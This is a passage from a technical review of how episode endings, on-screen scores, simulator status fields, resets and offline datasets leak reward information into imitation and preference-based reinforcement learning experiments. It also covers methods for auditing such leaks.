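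The robot could plausibly have earned that score by standing still, because Hopper gives a bonus of 1 point per step for staying alive, which adds up to about 1,000 by the 1,000-step limit. Kostrikov and colleagues do not describe what their agent did, but Pardo and colleagues saw some Hopper agents stay in place and collect this bonus in their own experiments. If the same thing happened here, the endings taught the robot to stay up but little about moving to the right.

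The bias hurt performance on tasks that reward speed. Kostrikov and colleagues recorded people steering a simulated robot arm to reach a block, or to push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. The agent trained with the positive formula completely failed to imitate them, even with 600 demonstrations.

A later paper, *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021), shows how much the sign of the reward can affect results. Wang and Li trained agents on several simulated robots with eight reward formulas and five expert recordings. The table gives their normalised scores for the three formulas above, where a score of about 1 matches the expert.

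| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The choice of formula hardly matters for HalfCheetah and Reacher, whose episodes always run to the time limit. For the other three robots, which can end an episode early by falling or leaving a healthy range, the choice determines whether the agent matches the expert or learns nothing. The demonstrations were equally good in every case.

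Wang and Li suggest that survival bias may be less widespread than people think, since the positive formula did well everywhere. But the derivation above suggests that the bias was present and pushed these robots towards the task. A benchmark containing only robots that must not fall will always favour formulas with a positive sign.

Positive rewards did not guarantee good results, though. The formula e^D, which gives a reward between 1 and 2.72 per step, failed on Ant and scored only 0.24 on Walker2d. Wang and Li suspect that giving a reward of at least 1 for even the least expert-like action harms early learning. The results also depended on the learning algorithm. On another walking robot, the third formula did poorly with one algorithm and very well with another.

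### A pair of tasks that differ only in sign

A researcher who tests only on tasks where the agent should prolong the episode, or only on tasks where it should end it early, cannot tell a biased learner from a good one. The diagnostic suite *DERAIL* therefore includes a pair of tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, with the same three states, actions and rules for ending the episode. The agent can move back and forth between two states until a limit of ten steps, or move to the third state and end the episode. Every state is worth +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should continue to the limit in the first task and end the episode as soon as it can in the second.

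The researchers ran three implementations of GAIL, the best-known adversarial imitation method, with 15 random seeds each and demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. Someone who tested only one of these tasks could have found a large difference between implementations and mistaken it for a difference in how well they imitate.

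*DERAIL* also tested the preference method of Christiano and colleagues, using a synthetic oracle. In each EarlyTerm task, all clips of the same length have the same total reward, so the comparisons contain no information. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than random. *DERAIL* attributes this to the reward model keeping the values from its random initialisation, as the added-constant argument predicts. A single successful run on such a task is therefore very weak evidence that the agent learned from feedback.

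### When an episode can end well or badly

The agent in the corridor had only one way to finish early. When an episode can end in either success or failure, a constant negative reward still makes the agent finish quickly, but it may do so by failing. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested this in five small grid worlds. They compared rewards from a trained discriminator with constant rewards from a discriminator whose output was fixed at 0.5. They call the third formula in the earlier table "neutral".

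| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant positive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant negative | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned, always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned, always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned, neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

In Empty, the agent only has to reach a goal square, and the episode ends only there. An agent given a constant negative reward solves this task completely, so a perfect score is not evidence of learning from demonstrations. DoorKey episodes also end only at the goal, but the agent first has to find a key and open a door, and the hint from the ending was only enough for partial success.

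In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. The agent learned to go to the nearest door. Jena and colleagues report its success rate as 25% in their text, which is chance level, but 38% in their table. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the agent has opened the red one first. With a constant reward the agent never completed this task, so the demonstrations were responsible for the success of agents trained with them.

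DistShift has a goal and pools of lava, and touching either ends the episode. Agents trained with the constant reward still succeeded 65% of the time. That figure comes from only three training runs, which Jena and colleagues do not report separately, so two runs may have learned to end the episode at the goal and one in the lava.

The neutral formula did best in every grid world but failed on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant in Wang and Li's experiments. In a short grid world, ending early does limited damage to an agent's chances of finding the goal, but a walking robot that begins by falling over as fast as it can may never produce the behaviour that would earn a positive reward. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither paper tested it.

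In the essay *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Dsouza (2022) could not reproduce learning from a constant reward, despite trying several constants on grid worlds and three-dimensional mazes that the agent saw as images. Dsouza suggests that learning from images may have been too hard, or that the settings or the discount factor may have been wrong.

Agents did learn quickly when their reward came from a discriminator trained only on their own behaviour, without the expert's recordings, while a standard imitation method that used the recordings failed. Dsouza argues that such a discriminator gives the agent no useful signal, so the agent must have learned from how episodes ended. But the discriminator kept training, and its output could have differed between familiar and unfamiliar images, so this result is weaker evidence than success with a truly constant reward would have been.

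The same reward failed in a grid world with both a goal and lava, where hurrying to the nearest ending doesn't help. Along with the 65% on DistShift, this suggests that adding a second, bad ending makes the leak unreliable but doesn't always close it. Dsouza also found that agents learning from images were less sensitive to the leak on Hopper and Walker, so the effect that Kostrikov and colleagues measured on Hopper may not hold for every way of observing the robot.

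### When people supply the constant

Human trainers can introduce the bias themselves. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) had people train agents by pressing one key for +1 and another for −1. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to cross a grid to a goal at least 19 steps away. People tend to give more reward than punishment, and 86.6% of the trainers created "positive circuits", loops that the agent could repeat for a net gain in reward.

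Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step forward and nothing for a step back. With γ at 0.99, walking straight to the goal is worth about 17, while stepping forward and back forever is worth about 50. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent always steps forward and reaches the goal. If γ is above 0.618, an agent one step from the goal does better by turning back. Jena and colleagues derive the same threshold for an agent with a perfect discriminator and only positive rewards.

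The experiment followed this pattern, with performance best at low values of γ and collapsing as γ approached 1. Among the far-sighted agents, those that performed well had received the most negative reward. Short-sighted agents learned the task from the trainers' feedback, so the feedback contained enough information to teach it, but the episode's ending made that feedback misleading for agents that looked further ahead.

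Knox and Stone then removed the episode's ending. When the robot reached the goal, it moved back to the start as if by an ordinary step, and later rewards still counted. Performance was generally high for all values of γ below 1. The problem partly returned with algorithms that mainly update states near the agent's current position, as many practical algorithms do. This is because such an agent can get caught in a rewarding loop before it has learned what lies beyond the goal.

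### Lost information or lost practice?

Ending an episode once the agent has failed or succeeded also saves time, because the agent would learn little from the rest of the episode and a reset gives it another attempt. If performance drops when researchers remove an ending, the cause may therefore be missing information, fewer attempts, or both.

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, report one of the largest drops. Their agents followed written instructions, such as "put the green ball next to the red key", in a grid world called BabyAI. The environment normally ends an episode when the agent completes the task. Imitation learning should not depend on the environment detecting success, so the researchers gave the agent a "Done" action that ends the episode and added this action to the end of every expert recording. They then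 compared training with and without endings triggered by "Done".

| Task | Success with "Done" endings | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a named object | 99.7% | 63.8% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 99.2% | 47.3% |
| Put one object next to another | 99.6% | 15.9% |

These figures do not measure the size of a leak from the environment. The agent chooses when to use the "Done" action, so it learns nothing from the action about whether it has succeeded. It learns from the expert recordings when a task is complete, and those recordings are the declared feedback.

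Żołna and colleagues attribute the benefit to richer data, because shorter episodes allow more attempts in the same number of steps. If a task takes 10 steps and the limit is 60, ending the episode when the task is done gives the agent six times as many attempts. They also stopped every run after 48 hours, so a slow agent would look like one that had failed.

Timing may also account for some of the drop. Their agents received a reward only at the end of an episode. Without "Done", that reward presumably arrived long after the agent had completed the task, with many irrelevant actions in between, and the discriminator had to compare these long episodes with recordings that stopped at the moment of success. This would make the feedback harder to use, even though none of it was removed.

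The published figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed to the drop. Giving both groups the same number of episodes, however long that took, would show how much of the drop comes from fewer attempts. On present evidence, lost efficiency and delayed reward seem more likely to explain most of it than lost information about the task.

Rewarding only the end of an episode avoids survival bias, an advantage that Żołna and colleagues mention as a reason for their design. If each episode gives a single reward, adding a constant to that reward adds the same amount to long and short episodes, apart from discounting. But the agent gets less information about which of its actions mattered.

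A more recent experiment separates the end of an episode from its reward more cleanly. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents that start with a partly competent policy and learn from emergency stops, which a simulated supervisor triggers when they misbehave. Each stop normally carries a penalty of −1. In one test on a spacecraft-landing game, the researchers set the reward to zero throughout but still treated each stop as a termination.

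With no reward to learn from, the agent should have kept its original policy. Instead it learned to avoid being stopped, and it landed successfully far less often. Pronovost and colleagues explain that a policy cannot collect any more reward once the episode ends, so the loss from an early ending outweighs everything else in its objective. The kind of algorithm they used also adds a bonus for varied actions to the return. When the agent has a finite set of actions, this bonus is never negative, so it can reward the agent for prolonging the episode even if the researcher has set every environment reward to zero.

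In this case the supervisor's stops were the declared feedback, but they also reached the agent by a second route the researchers had not intended. They fixed this by treating each stop as a truncation. The episode still ends, but the update includes the estimated value of the next state, so only the explicit penalty makes the agent avoid stops.

### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

By convention, the absorbing state that follows the end of an episode gives zero reward forever. Adding a constant c to the reward can therefore change how policies rank, because c is added only to the steps before the ending. If the absorbing state also gave c at every step, the constant would add c / (1 − γ) in total to every policy's return, however soon its episode ended, and the ranking would not change.

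Kostrikov and colleagues based their fix on this idea. They added one number to each observation, set to 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and let the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state as it does for any other. If expert recordings often end at a goal, the discriminator learns to associate the absorbing state with experts and gives it a high reward. If episodes end in falls, which experts rarely have, it associates the state with the agent and gives it a low reward. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations it had previously failed to imitate.

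A similar repair is possible for comparisons. Suppose that clips can run past the end of an episode, and that steps in the absorbing state count as zero. Clip A has three ordinary steps worth c each, and clip B has one ordinary step followed by two in the absorbing state, so their total rewards differ by 2c. If people choose A 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives 2c = 1, so c is 0.5. The level of the reward then comes from the labellers' opinion of the ending instead of a convention or a random initialisation.

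The repair works less well when episodes can end in several ways. All endings lead to the same absorbing state, so the discriminator cannot give the goal a better long-term reward than the lava. Jena and colleagues found that the repair succeeded every time in Empty but only 26% of the time in GoToDoor, about as often as choosing one of the four doors at random. It succeeded 76% of the time in DistShift. They used their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, which may explain some of the shortfall.

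The *imitation* documentation raises a more basic objection. The repair corrects the bias, but it "merely ensures that different algorithms are all able to equally exploit" the information in how episodes end. On Hopper, for instance, the designer's rule already sends bad postures to the absorbing state, so the discriminator can learn that experts are rarely in that state instead of learning from the joint angles what makes a posture bad.

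With the repair, the agent learns from the demonstrations, which are declared feedback, whether ending an episode is good or bad. But the designer still chooses which states end an episode, and on a task like CartPole that choice defines nearly the whole task. The repair is an improvement for an engineer who wants a working robot, because the learner no longer depends on a lucky choice of formula. But the result still includes the designer's help, so a researcher who wants to know what an agent can learn from feedback alone needs episodes whose length does not depend on the agent.

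## Scores, counters and status fields the agent can read

Even when every episode has the same length, an agent may be able to read its score off the screen. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score because it could "in theory" reveal the reward. They report no run with the score visible, so they give no estimate of how much seeing it would have helped the agent. Later experiments give some idea of the effect, although most trained agents on the true reward instead of human comparisons.

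### When the reward model reads the score

Suppose labellers judge clips of a shooting game from video that hides the score, but the reward model's images show it. The labellers usually prefer the clip in which the agent hits more ships, which is also the one in which the score rises more. The reward model could fit their choices by learning what ships, shots and hits look like, but detecting a change in the score's digits is much easier. If it learns to do that instead, the policy trains on something very close to the game's own reward, and the labellers have contributed little beyond the fact that a rising score is good.

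Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a reward model that relied on the score. They trained networks to predict the true reward at each step from the last four frames of an expert agent's play, then blurred one patch of the image at a time to see which patches changed the prediction. The score display mattered most consistently in the submarine game *Seaquest*, while the ball did in *Breakout*, where players use it to knock out bricks.

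The difference arises because *Seaquest* updates its displayed score in the same step as the reward, while *Breakout* updates it one step later, too late to help with the prediction. When the researchers removed the score from the images, the *Breakout* model's output stayed the same and the *Seaquest* model's became much noisier.

The one-step delay would probably not protect an experiment that uses human comparisons. Labellers compare whole clips, which lasted 25 steps in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments. Unless the agent scores on the last step, the digits change before the clip ends, so a reward model could still rank most clips by counting the changes. A reward that arrives one step late is also nearly as useful for training a policy. This conclusion is an inference, because Michaud and colleagues trained their models on step-by-step rewards, not comparisons.

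### When the policy reads the score

Training pushes an agent only towards what the reward model values, so seeing the score does not by itself teach the agent what to do. But the agent can use the score to tell where it is in the game. If the game always plays out the same way, a score of 340 may identify one moment, and the agent can learn which button to press at 340 without looking at anything else. This undermines the claim that the agent learned to respond to the game.

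Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) report an extreme case in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving further along, and tested them on 11 unseen levels. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes a timer, still reached the training target of 5,000 reward.

They then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains are two to three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40. All of the agents received the true reward, so the experiment doesn't test learning from feedback, but it shows that an agent can get through its training levels while ignoring the game itself.

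### When the labeller reads the score

If the score appears in the labellers' video, they can compare two numbers instead of judging the play.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how people respond to such numbers. Participants learned what each object on a grid was worth, then compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle. One group saw each path's total reward, and another saw its regret, which measures how far the decisions along the path fell short of the best available ones. A control group saw neither. The three groups had 124 people in total.

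Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but their choices shifted towards whichever number they saw (p < 0.01 for both). In most comparisons, reward functions learned from those choices also produced near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the control group's choices. The participants already knew the true reward, so the numbers mainly saved them arithmetic. Labellers who understood the task less well might rely more on a displayed number, but the study did not test this.

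Christiano and colleagues told their Atari labellers to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore whether one agent had more lives or had reached a more advanced level. This discourages labellers from comparing totals, but it does not rule out using a score that rises during the clip, since the rise is part of what happened.

The remedy depends on who can see the score. If it is hidden only from the labellers, the reward model can still use the digits, because good play and a rising score go together. Labellers can still choose by score if it is hidden only from the reward model. If it is hidden from both but not from the policy, the policy can use it to tell roughly how far the game has progressed. Covering the score with one black rectangle is enough for the policy and the reward model if they share their images, but the labellers' video may come from a separate recording that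 has to be masked too. A researcher who wants the labellers to see the score can leave it visible and say so when claiming what the agent learned from.

### Status fields outside the picture

A simulator can also pass on this kind of information without displaying it. Dsouza points to two fields in Gym's "info" dictionary. One, `TimeLimit.truncated`, records whether an episode ended because time ran out. The other, `is_success`, appears in a set of robotics tasks and records whether the robot has achieved its goal. If the task is only to reach a goal, `is_success` is practically the same as the true reward.

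Library code may use these fields even if they don't appear in the researcher's own script. Dsouza quotes an example from Stable Baselines 3, a popular collection of learning algorithms. When an episode ends with the timeout flag set, the code adds the discounted value estimate for the final observation to the last reward, so that the time limit does not count as a termination.

The correction is sound, but it uses a field intended for diagnostics to change the numbers the policy trains on. The flag is harmless if every episode runs to the limit, but otherwise its absence shows which episodes ended early.

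An auditor can search the training code and its libraries for every place that reads "info", then run the program with an empty dictionary to see what changes. Emptying the dictionary also removes the timeout flag, however, so the code above treats every timeout as a termination. The seals project, which provides fixed-length versions of standard tasks, avoids this in its CartPole by returning an empty dictionary and never reporting that an episode is done.

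*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a success flag can contribute. In one task, a simulated robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers trained a reward model on 52,326 synthetic preferences, and the resulting policy succeeded in about 1% of attempts, compared with 97% for a policy trained on the true reward. More data, a larger network and removing irrelevant inputs did not solve the problem. Performance improved drastically when they added one input indicating whether the robot had scratched successfully.

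The reward model already had all the measurements needed to compute the flag, including the contact position and the force, but it had failed to learn how to combine them. Tien and colleagues added the flag openly, to diagnose this failure. If an experimenter accidentally left such a field in the observations and then claimed that the robot had learned scratching from preferences, much of the robot's success could be due to the flag instead.

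### Testing whether a display matters

Neither good performance nor an accurate reward model rules out this kind of leak. On another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, the reward model predicted 96.6% of unseen preferences correctly, but the policy trained on it spun the arm around and succeeded in only 10% of attempts. Accuracy on unseen comparisons therefore shows little about which features a reward model relies on.

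An easy first test is a probe, a small network that tries to predict the true reward from the suspect part of the screen alone. The auditor crops each frame to just the score, gives the probe as many frames as the reward model receives, and has it predict which of two clips earned more, where random guessing is right half the time. Whole clips work better than single steps, because a step-by-step probe would wrongly indicate that the delayed score in *Breakout* doesn't reveal the reward. Such a probe could also look accurate without having learned anything. If the agent scores on 2% of steps, a probe that always predicts "no point" is right 98% of the time.

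For comparison, the auditor can train a second probe on the rest of the screen. If the probe trained on the score alone reaches 95% accuracy and the second reaches 70%, the reward model will probably come to rely on the score. A probe only shows that the information is available, so the auditor has to change the display to find out whether a trained model uses it.

The simplest change is to cover the display and run the trained model on the same clips. The result can be ambiguous because a model that has never seen a black rectangle may behave oddly for that reason alone. Covering an unimportant area of the same size helps check for this. A false display, such as a frozen counter or digits copied from another moment, is often better because the image still looks like an ordinary frame. If the predicted reward for hitting a ship disappears when the counter is frozen, the model was reading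 the counter.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, did this with a trained policy in *Amidar*, a game similar to *Pac-Man*. They used a version of the game that let them change the displayed score in four ways:

- reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replace it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fix it at one value for the whole game
- start it at 3,000 and count down

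The results are averages over 50 samples of up to 1,000 steps each. All four false scores changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. An agent that ignored the score would have played about as well as before, so this agent evidently depended on it.

Even if a test changes a reward model's predictions, the agent's behaviour may not change. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model in a small grid world where the agent earns a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal square. The agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so the model learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. In a world with two goals, one always remained visible, so the model's outputs were wrong. Yet a policy trained on those outputs earned almost the same return as one trained on the true reward. An auditor therefore has to train a new policy to find out how a display affects behaviour.

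### Masking after training and masking during training

Covering a display after training shows whether the finished agent depends on it, while covering it from the start shows whether the method can succeed without it. The results can differ because an agent may rely on a visible score even if it could have learned well without one. The *Amidar* agent did worse with a false score, and the *Sonic* agents did better on new levels after training without a scoreboard.

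Conversely, a finished reward model's predictions may not depend on the score even though they did early in training, when the model had few comparisons to learn from. Relying on the score then would have improved the agent's behaviour, and so produced more informative clips. Only retraining with the display hidden throughout can rule this out.

The most informative experiment for testing a claim about feedback would train agents with and without the display at several numbers of comparisons, such as 100, 350 and 700. If the display gives the agent information that is supposed to come from the labellers, it should make the most difference when there are few comparisons.

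The benchmark agent, which is trained on the true reward, needs the same mask. Michaud and colleagues' results show why. They trained the reward models with the score visible, then trained policies on those models with the score either visible or hidden. The table gives the returns under the true reward.

| Game | Policy trained on | Score visible | Score removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | True reward | 360 | 259 |
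| *Breakout* | Reward model | 142 | 90 |
| *Seaquest* | True reward | 1,746 | 934 |
| *Seaquest* | Reward model | 712 | 540 |

The drop from 712 to 540 in *Seaquest* may not be due to the reward model losing the digits it relied on, because the policy trained on the true reward lost an even larger share of its return. In *Breakout*, the return fell by more than a third even though the reward model did not use the score. The policies may have been using the score themselves, or the differences may be noise, since the paper gives no spread for these figures.

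The conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. Without access to the score, the *Seaquest* policy trained on the reward model earned 58% as much as a policy trained on the true reward that also couldn't see the score. It earned 31% as much as the true-reward policy that could see it.

### What saliency maps can add

Michaud and colleagues used a blurring method that produces a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that influence a network's output. Making these maps doesn't require retraining the network, so they are a quick way to look for suspicious displays.

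*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) tested the method on a leak the researchers had planted. They added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame to encode a strong agent's most probable action, and trained other agents to predict the strong agent's choices. Control agents received random hint pixels. In all three games, the maps differed clearly between the two groups. This was an easy case, because the hints gave away the whole answer and the researchers knew where to look.

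In the *Amidar* experiment, the score was often as prominent on the maps as the player's own character. It stayed that prominent when the researchers falsified it, even though the agent's performance changed. With one type of map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in prominence was only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it or how badly a false score would hurt its play.

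Researchers have often relied on saliency maps without this kind of check. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims based on such maps from 11 papers. Forty were explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One of the untested claims, from a 2016 paper, was that a *Breakout* agent might struggle on the second screen because only the score distinguished it from the first. The paper proposed training an agent without those pixels. Researchers can reasonably use a saliency map to choose which part of the screen to falsify, but they still need to run the test.

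### What a mask cannot or should not hide

Even careful masking can leave other signs of progress on the screen. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained reward models on 12 ranked recordings of each Atari game in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They hid the score and remaining lives in every game, the oxygen meter and count of rescued divers in *Seaquest*, and the lower half of the *Enduro* dashboard, which shows the car's position in the race.

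Brown and colleagues' maps of the *Enduro* reward model still highlighted the odometer. In *Q\*bert*, where the player changes the colour of stairs by hopping on them, the frame with the highest predicted reward came from the second level, which has a different colour scheme. Players must finish the first level to reach it, so the colours can serve as a level counter. The training procedure may have encouraged this. For most games, including *Q\*bert*, the clip from the better recording never started earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one. Brown and colleagues chose clips this way partly to favour rewards that grow as the game progresses, but it also favours anything on the screen that changes with progress.

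Hiding the colours in *Q\*bert* would make little sense, because changing them is the task. Christiano and colleagues told their labellers to prefer clips in which the agent changed more of them.

Some information appears in too many parts of the screen to hide. Even with the speedometer hidden in *Enduro*, the movement of the road shows how fast the car is going. In *Sonic*, Song and colleagues found that their saliency maps highlighted clouds and background textures as well as the timer, probably because the scenery moves backwards as the character advances.

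Hiding too much can also impair learning. In another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. When the reward model could observe everything the preferences depended on, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. When the reward model could not observe the food, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same restricted view. The missing information was therefore needed to learn what the preferences were about, but not to perform the task.

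Hiding the oxygen meter in *Seaquest* could have a similar effect. Christiano and colleagues asked labellers to mark a submarine down for running out of air, but a reward model without the meter in its input would have trouble distinguishing this from other ways of losing the submarine.

As a rough test, a researcher can hide any display that a player with a different goal would not need. Someone who only wanted to explore the sea floor would still need to see the oxygen level, but not the score. The number of lives left is harder to classify. Any player might be more careful on the last life, but a drop in the count also marks an event that the designer considered a failure. In such cases the researcher can train agents with and without the display and report both results.

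## Resets, starting points and stored data

A black rectangle is enough to cover a score, but the end of an episode is harder to hide because the simulator still has to restart the game. Without the end-of-episode flag, dying is an ordinary step that leads to the opening screen. What the agent learns from that step depends on how much reward it can expect from the start of the game compared with the point where it died.

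### What a hidden reset is worth

If a reward model outputs the same number everywhere, the agent has no reason to seek or avoid a hidden reset to the opening screen. When rewards differ from place to place, a reset can support the feedback or work against it. Suppose labellers want a robot to stand, so standing earns 1 per step and lying down earns 0. If the simulator puts the robot back on its feet after every fall, the reset works against the feedback because the robot loses almost no reward by falling.

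The effect is more consistent for agents that receive a reward for novelty. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with no other reward. A network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the agent's reward is the size of the prediction error. Places the agent has visited often are easy to predict, so they give little reward.

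Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode flag because, with it, a constant reward for staying alive is enough to produce a high score in games such as *Breakout*. Without the flag, the agent should avoid dying "only if it is boring". The agents did learn to stay alive, because dying returned them to the beginning of the game, which was boring in the sense that they could already predict it well.

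The cost of a reset to such an agent can be large. Suppose the newest part of a game earns 1 per step and the opening earns 0.1, and that it takes 50 steps to get back to the new part after a death. With γ at 0.99, the agent loses

0.9 × (1 − 0.99^50) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 36

which is as much as 36 immediate steps of full reward, although nobody has told it that dying is bad.

In *Breakout*, seeking novelty also tends to raise the score. Each brick the ball knocks out makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, while losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. Across the Atari games, curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of games with one type of image processing and in 70% with another. In some, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, they could do worse than the random agent.

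Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty and score often go together because game designers lead players through a sequence of new challenges. The resets probably contributed too, but the experiments don't show how much. To find out, researchers could send the agent to an unfamiliar place after each death and see whether it still avoids dying.

An experiment that combines human feedback with a novelty bonus therefore gives the agent a second source of guidance about dying, even when the flag is hidden. Christiano and colleagues describe no novelty bonus, so their Atari policies probably didn't get this extra guidance. But their reward model took four consecutive frames as input, so it may have learned to recognise a death by the sudden return to the opening screen instead of by the events that caused it. The labellers would still have supplied the judgement that dying is bad, but the environment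 would have made it much easier to learn.

### Starting near the goal

The starting point can also help the agent, because whoever chooses it usually knows where the goal is. In a corridor with a wall at one end and a goal N steps away at the other, an agent that steps left or right at random and starts x steps from the wall needs N² − x² steps on average to reach the goal. If N is 20, that is 400 steps from the wall but only 76 from two steps away from the goal. An agent that starts close to the goal will succeed by accident early in training, which gives the labellers successes to choose and the policy rewarded behaviour to repeat.

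Whether an agent learns to reach a goal can depend on how far away it starts. In one of Burda and colleagues' experiments, agents started in the room of a nine-room maze that was furthest from the goal. An agent rewarded only at the goal did not find it in any trial, while one that also received the novelty reward typically learned to reach it every time. If the episodes had begun next to the goal, the first agent might have succeeded too, and the novelty reward would have looked unnecessary.

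Some researchers have tested Atari agents from positions sampled from a person's game. Machado and colleagues warn that researchers may find it difficult to choose such positions without bias, and that scores from different positions are not comparable. For example, an agent can score 21 points in a full game of *Pong*, but fewer in a game that starts late. Training an agent from such positions would give it part of a demonstration, because every episode would begin at a position that a person had reached.

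A simulator may also reset the agent only when it succeeds. A jump back to the start then signals success as clearly as an `is_success` field, and a reward model that sees several frames can use it. If both success and failure cause a reset, the jump shows only that one of them occurred. Resetting on success may also teach a novelty-seeking agent to stay just short of the goal, because each time it gets there it loses access to the unexplored area around it.

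### Replaying a memorised game

The original Atari console had no source of randomness, so in the simulator most researchers used, each game always began in the same state and the same sequence of actions always had the same result. An agent could score well by memorising one good sequence and ignoring the screen.

Machado and colleagues tested this with a program called the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions and observations it has tried, finds the one with the highest return, and replays it, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

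They then added "sticky actions", which give the simulator a 25% chance at each time step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, all 20 changes happen on time in only about 0.3% of attempts. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a standard method that learns to respond to the screen.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
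|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute outscored DQN in two games when they were deterministic, but in none with sticky actions. Sticky actions barely affected DQN. Varying only the start is a weaker test. A common method is to have the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the beginning, but this has no effect in *Freeway*, and every game is still deterministic after the start. Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute still do well with this method.

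Identical restarts, like a visible score, allow an agent trained on human comparisons to learn one approved sequence of button presses instead of learning to play the game. Learning the sequence might also take fewer comparisons. The restarts themselves give the agent no information about what its trainers want, which the Brute got from the true score.

### Recordings that stop when the agent fails

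In offline reinforcement learning, the agent never acts during training. It learns from a fixed set of recordings, in which each step contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Researchers also use such datasets for preference learning, with clips taken from the recordings. Training involves no resets, but the recordings still show where earlier episodes ended. For example, if recording stopped whenever a robot fell, the long recordings are those where it stayed up.

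Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can be enough to teach the task. They replaced the true reward in standard datasets with three wrong ones:

- zero at every step
- a random number between 0 and 1 at every step
- the true reward with its sign reversed

The agents still performed well on many datasets. Shin, Dragan and Brown had already seen this with zero and random rewards in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), but Li and colleagues explained it more fully.

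The explanation depends on pessimism, which most offline algorithms have in some form. An offline agent can't try actions, so its value estimates for actions missing from the recordings are unreliable, and some will be far too high. A pessimistic algorithm therefore gives unfamiliar actions low values or penalises departures from the recorded behaviour. The agent then prefers actions that keep it among recorded states, including later in the episode. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

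One example is a small grid world containing lava and a key. The true reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move. The dataset has 500 episodes of at most 20 steps each. In 100 of them, the agent takes the best route to the key and stays there until the limit. In the other 400, it touches the lava and the recording stops.

Reversing the rewards makes lava worth 1 and the key worth −1, yet the pessimistic agent still goes to the key. If the lava recordings stop after five steps, the lava route earns 1.04 but leads to a state from which the dataset contains no further move. The algorithm values such a state below anything the agent could earn. With a pessimism setting of 1, that value is −17, which brings the lava route's total to about −16. The route to the key earns only −0.92, but its recordings continue to the limit, so it avoids this penalty. A second,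 smaller penalty for rarely recorded moves does not change which route ranks higher.

The pessimistic agent earned 0.92 in true reward, the best possible return, whether it trained on true, zero, random or reversed rewards. An agent that copied the most common recorded action in each state walked into the lava and earned −1.19. The dataset contained only two routes, so the algorithm only had to choose the one that kept going. The example shows how the effect works but not how often it occurs.

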